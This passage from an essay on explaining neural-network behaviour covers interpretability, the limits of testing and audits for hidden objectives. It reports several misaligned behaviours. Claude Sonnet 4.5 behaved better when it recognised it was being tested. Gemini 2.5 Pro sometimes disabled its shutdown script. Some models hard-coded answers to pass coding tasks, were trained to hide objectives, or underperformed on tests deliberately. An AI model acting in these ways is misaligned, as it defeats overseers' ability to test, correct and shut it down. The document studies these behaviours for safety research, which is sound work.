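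Testing on new inputs rules out a different kind of false match. A mapping with a separate entry for each sum can fit the 5,000 sums used to build it, but it has no entries for the other 5,000. A mapping that has itself learned to add would pass this test, so researchers also need to try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about which computation a system performs should stay connected to generalisation and prediction.

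Simplicity can help to choose between the remaining accounts. One can compare the combined length of each algorithm, its mapping and a list of the cases it gets wrong. The reversed code adds only "subtract from 20" to the description of the min strategy, whereas a table of 10,000 sums adds 10,000 entries. The result depends on the language of the descriptions, and Anderson had already complained that parsimony is subjective. The comparison also tests the description more than the system. Sternberg's participants apparently searched to the end of a list even after passing the digit they wanted, so Buller is right that the simplest or most efficient process need not be the real one.

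Correctly predicting the results of new interventions is stronger evidence for an account than having a short description. The pizza account of modular addition, for example, correctly predicted which sums would fail with only one circle left. A mapping that only recorded the network's usual states would have given no reason to expect those failures. But a successful prediction can rule out one rival account and still leave earlier steps of the process in doubt, as happened in the later dispute over the clock account.

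## For which purposes the demand applies to neural networks

Finding out what process a network uses takes a lot of work, and whether it is worth doing depends on what the network is for. A psychologist may use a network as a model of how children add. Another researcher may study the same network for its own sake, and a company may sell it in a product that has to add correctly.

When a network answers 9 to 3+6, a psychologist using it to model children's addition still needs to know whether it reached the answer as children do. A researcher studying the network itself wants to know how it reached the answer, whether or not children add that way. A company using the network wants to know whether its answers will stay right, so the steps matter to the company only if knowing them reveals something that testing doesn't.

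### Networks as models of human thought

The demand to explain behaviour by its process is strictest for psychologists, because their claims are about people. The philosopher Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a perfect model of cognition would replicate cognitive processes. Centaur's critics objected that a model can match people's choices without replicating those processes.

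A network can even pass a psychological test without having the ability that the test measures in people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) discusses tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one test, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, passed many tests like this. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the tests so that the person would no longer be mistaken, for example by making the bag transparent, the model often still answered as if she were.

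Other researchers later found that many of these errors came more from the model's failure to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag than from trouble reasoning about beliefs. The model often answered correctly when the researchers told it that people could see inside. The wrong answers alone could not show which ability was missing.

Some psychological claims don't require a network to follow the same steps as people. Mickey and McClelland used their network to argue that the mix of equations in textbooks can teach a learner to add all the numbers in an equation. That argument requires the network to learn from its examples roughly as children do, but not to work through an equation as they do. But a psychologist who claims that children count up from the larger number needs a model that does the same.

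### Psychologists' methods for language models

Ku and colleagues study language models for their own sake and look for suitable methods at each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, they start from what training rewards. If a model learns by predicting text, common answers should be easier for it to produce, and likely sentences easier to decode. GPT-4 counted 30 letters more reliably than 29. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. A program that decoded one letter at a time would do equally well on both. Current models may well score higher.

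This prediction came from the model's training objective, without an account of its steps, so it partly supports the view that inputs, outputs and goals are enough to explain behaviour. But such predictions have limits. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers know a language model's hardware, code and objective, yet its abilities keep surprising them.

Ideas about process can suggest further tests. Psychologists have found that people who take in several objects at once tend to mix up their features. Ku and colleagues report similar mistakes in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models easily find an object that stands out. When only a combination of features sets the target apart, as with a red circle among red squares and blue circles, they do worse as the number of objects grows. Like people who have no time to count, they are also accurate about how many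 objects an image contains only when there are few. These results suggest that the models process the objects in parallel, though another process might produce the same mistakes. The hypothesis gives testers a good idea of which images to try next.

The same approach can uncover associations that don't appear in a model's direct answers. GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked whether women are poor managers. But when researchers asked it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben. The test uses only inputs and outputs, so anyone can run it without the weights. Psychologists developed it for people because they suspected that direct answers and automatic associations come from different processes.

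### Lookup tables and representations

Yetman argues that we can't explain some of what language models do without referring to their internal representations. On his account, a state inside a system represents something if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing.
2. The system can use the information.
3. Using it helps the system to behave in a way that holds up under small changes in conditions.
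4. The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

The first condition has a standard measure. The information that Y carries about X is the drop in the entropy of X once Y is known:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a network adds random pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and one of its units is on whenever the sum is odd. The last digit of the sum is equally likely to be any of ten digits, so its entropy is log₂10, or 3.32 bits. Once we know whether the unit is on, five digits remain possible, and the entropy falls to 2.32 bits. The unit therefore carries one bit of information about the last digit.

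A probe could detect that bit even if the network didn't use it, so Yetman adds the other conditions. If turning the unit off during 36+59 makes the network give an even answer, this is evidence that the network uses the bit.

He wants to rule out the possibility that a language model works like Block's machine, by looking up stored responses. His main evidence comes from networks that respond correctly to inputs missing from their training. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They then trained it again with a quarter of all possible lines of play left out. A table of responses stored from that training would have no entries for the missing games, but the network's moves were still legal 99.98% of the time on games of every kind, including those left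 out.

Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 colour names with their numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The model might have memorised the real codes from the internet, so they also changed every code while preserving the distances and directions between colours. It then scored 36%.

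A critic could reply that a cleverer table would group similar inputs and give each group one response, which would let it handle new inputs. Yetman answers that the groups would represent what the inputs have in common. This is reasonable, but it weakens his conclusion. If a stored similarity counts as a representation, finding representations in a network rules out only the simplest tables. We still wouldn't know which representations the network uses or what it does with them, as the dispute over the clock and the pizza showed. He also accepts that success on new inputs doesn't prove that a network has representations. Researchers still have to look inside the network, and more than one account may fit what they find.

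### Can anyone write the explanation down?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's components do and by which steps. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that it could help scientists learn from AI systems that predict patterns in DNA and proteins, because these predictions often give biologists little insight.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the goal is probably out of reach for large networks. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can understand might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a model could be explained in about a billionth of its size, the model could probably be far smaller. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which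 are often the ones that matter for safety.

This argument works well for a whole model but less well for a single ability. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition takes only a few lines. A language model may contain a clumsy adding mechanism among billions of weights that do other things, so a short explanation of that mechanism wouldn't mean that the rest of the model could shrink. Some short accounts also predict the unusual cases, as Wen and colleagues' account of carries does. But there may be no short account of how a network recognises a pedestrian in a photograph if its answer depends on thousands of small cues.

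Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly most affected a network's output, hardly changed when researchers set the weights in some of its layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. After months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers at Google DeepMind found a group of components involved in one task, but these did worse when the format of the question changed slightly.

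These are good reasons to distrust an account that nobody has tested on random weights, new data and new formats, but some accounts do better on such tests. For instance, the neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied affected the answers to sums written in digits, words and computer code.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method of finding patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. This method also requires some knowledge of the network's internal representations, but they disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers about how much detail is useful.

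### What testing can miss

Suppose a company that sells a network first tests it on 10,000 random sums and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 0.0003. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the network gets fewer than 3 sums in 10,000 wrong. If customers ask for a million sums a day, the network could still get almost 300 of them wrong.

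More tests would lower this limit, and addition is easy to test. But the calculation assumes that customers ask for the same kinds of sums as the testers, and that the network behaves the same way in tests as in use.

The second assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay. When Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector, here a pattern associated with recognising a test, from the model's activations. With this pattern weakened, the model misbehaved about 8% of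 the time.

In principle, more realistic tests might have revealed the same behaviour, because a situation that looks like a test is a different input from one that doesn't. Someone who favours inputs and outputs can therefore say that the testers tried too few kinds of input. But a tester may not know which details make a test recognisable, and the intervention revealed the problem without anyone having to write a test that the model would treat as real use.

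The 8% is a rough estimate. The intervention removed only part of the model's ability to recognise tests, so the real rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because changing activations can cause behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. The researchers needed to find only one pattern in the activations, and did not need to know how the model recognises a test or how it then decides what to do. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of looking inside a model than for the value of knowing its whole process.

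### Do people explain themselves any better?

When a network decides who gets a loan or parole, the people affected may want to know why. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that some proposals demand more of algorithms than anyone demands of people. A loan officer may decide within seconds, partly because an applicant is well dressed, and later give a more respectable reason that she sincerely believes. Nobody expects her to describe the processes in her brain.

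They support a right to an explanation but think the explanation should be the kind people give each other, in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons for acting. A loan applicant can act on "your income is too low for this loan" but not on a list of activations. This is a convincing account of what to tell the applicant, but an engineer looking for a fault in the system may need the activations.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because one can want more transparency from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms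 in two kinds of situation. There are also practical reasons for a higher standard. A fault in one widely used network can affect every applicant, whereas prejudices vary between loan officers. Researchers can also examine and alter a network's activations in ways that would be impossible or unethical with a loan officer's brain.

Networks are also easier than people to check from the outside. If a bank says that its network rejected an application because of income, someone can raise the income on the form, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. A loan officer would remember the first application, which could affect the second decision. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained language models to be biased on medical questions, including one that tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They measured the bias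 with pairs of cases that differed only in the relevant detail. Someone has to suspect a reason first, but such a test can then confirm or refute it without any knowledge of the network's steps.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which described the Sonnet 4.5 case, had given up on a complete account of how networks work. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by measurable results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and that the field's practical successes have come from very incomplete knowledge of models.

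One reason for the change was their experience with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate activations into features like those in the trace of Haiku. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, but couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from trying to use the features. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

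The researchers now recommend trying the simplest method first, as they did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer where it could disable the script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

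That is a reasonable explanation of the behaviour, and it correctly predicted what would happen when the instructions changed. The team reached it without examining any activations. But they relied on the model's written reasoning, so the same approach might fail with a model that can leave the relevant reasoning out of its text.

Critics worry that this approach will crowd out real understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on an online forum, argues that interpretability research needs extra resources and now competes with methods that don't, so only work that scores well will survive. A commenter on the team's essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have foreseen how their theories would change the world.

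The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and points out that a correct prediction about a model can count as a measurable result. The pizza account of modular addition meets that standard because it correctly predicted a network's mistakes. This reply is less help to a theory that needs years of work before it predicts anything, because the team suggests looking for signs of success within about two weeks.

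### Audits with and without access to the inside

The most direct way to measure how much it helps to examine a model's internals is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth team, which had neither, did not.

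This doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. If the training data contains documents that describe or reward the hidden behaviour, a team can find it by reading them. The team would then know something about the model's history, the kind of outside cause Skinner recommended studying, but nothing about the steps of its computation. To separate the two kinds of access, an experiment would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one without the weights and data.

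*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, kept the training data out of the comparison. The researchers trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

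It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools also used only the model's inputs and outputs, and had success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used another language model to write many varied prompts. The most successful one had the model under investigation continue text outside the usual chat format.

The effect of tools that used the model's activations depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour and learned to hide it. The table shows the average effect of five such tools compared with conversation alone.

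| How the model acquired the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating discreet answers | Up 6.7 points |
| From example conversations | By imitating discreet answers | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | From discreet answers and confessions, marked good and bad | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | From discreet answers and confessions, marked good and bad | Down 3.8 points |

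Each group had the same number of models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. The losses occurred partly because the tools can be misleading. A steering vector meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator succeeded only 22.3% of the time when using it.

Looking inside the model still helped in some cases. Conversation alone exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and another tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But two of the outside tools found it 15 times. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the inside tools helped, while an outside tool succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

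These results depend on the investigator's skill as well as on the tools. When a model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following up this clue. The outside tools also did no better than conversation when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. A more capable investigator might therefore get more from both kinds of tool.

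Other comparisons are more favourable to examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which access to models' behaviour was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study in which an investigator identified the subject of a model's fine-tuning significantly more accurately by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting it.

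*Pando* (2026) suggests that looking inside a model can help when the model doesn't explain its decisions truthfully. The researchers trained small models to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, and controlled whether the models explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any method that looked inside. When they were misleading or absent, some of the inside methods helped, especially those that measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input. These sensitivity methods use the model's weights, but they show which inputs matter and leave out most of the steps between input and answer.

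How researchers make such test models can also distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original versions had lost some of their general ability, and some answered only yes or no even when asked for a reason, which made questioning them less informative. After retraining, the models that had recovered the most general ability tended to show the biggest gains with the logit lens, a method that turns intermediate activations into predicted words, as Yan did for addition. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens's performance also correlated with scores for general knowledge, at 0.76.

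Damaged models can therefore make a method look worse than it is. Training can also leave obvious traces of the hidden behaviour in a model's activations, which makes looking inside the model seem more useful than it would be for an ordinary one. Problems that develop gradually during normal training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. The Sonnet 4.5 case is closer to what a developer faces with a real product, because nobody planted the behaviour and the usual tests showed no sign of it.
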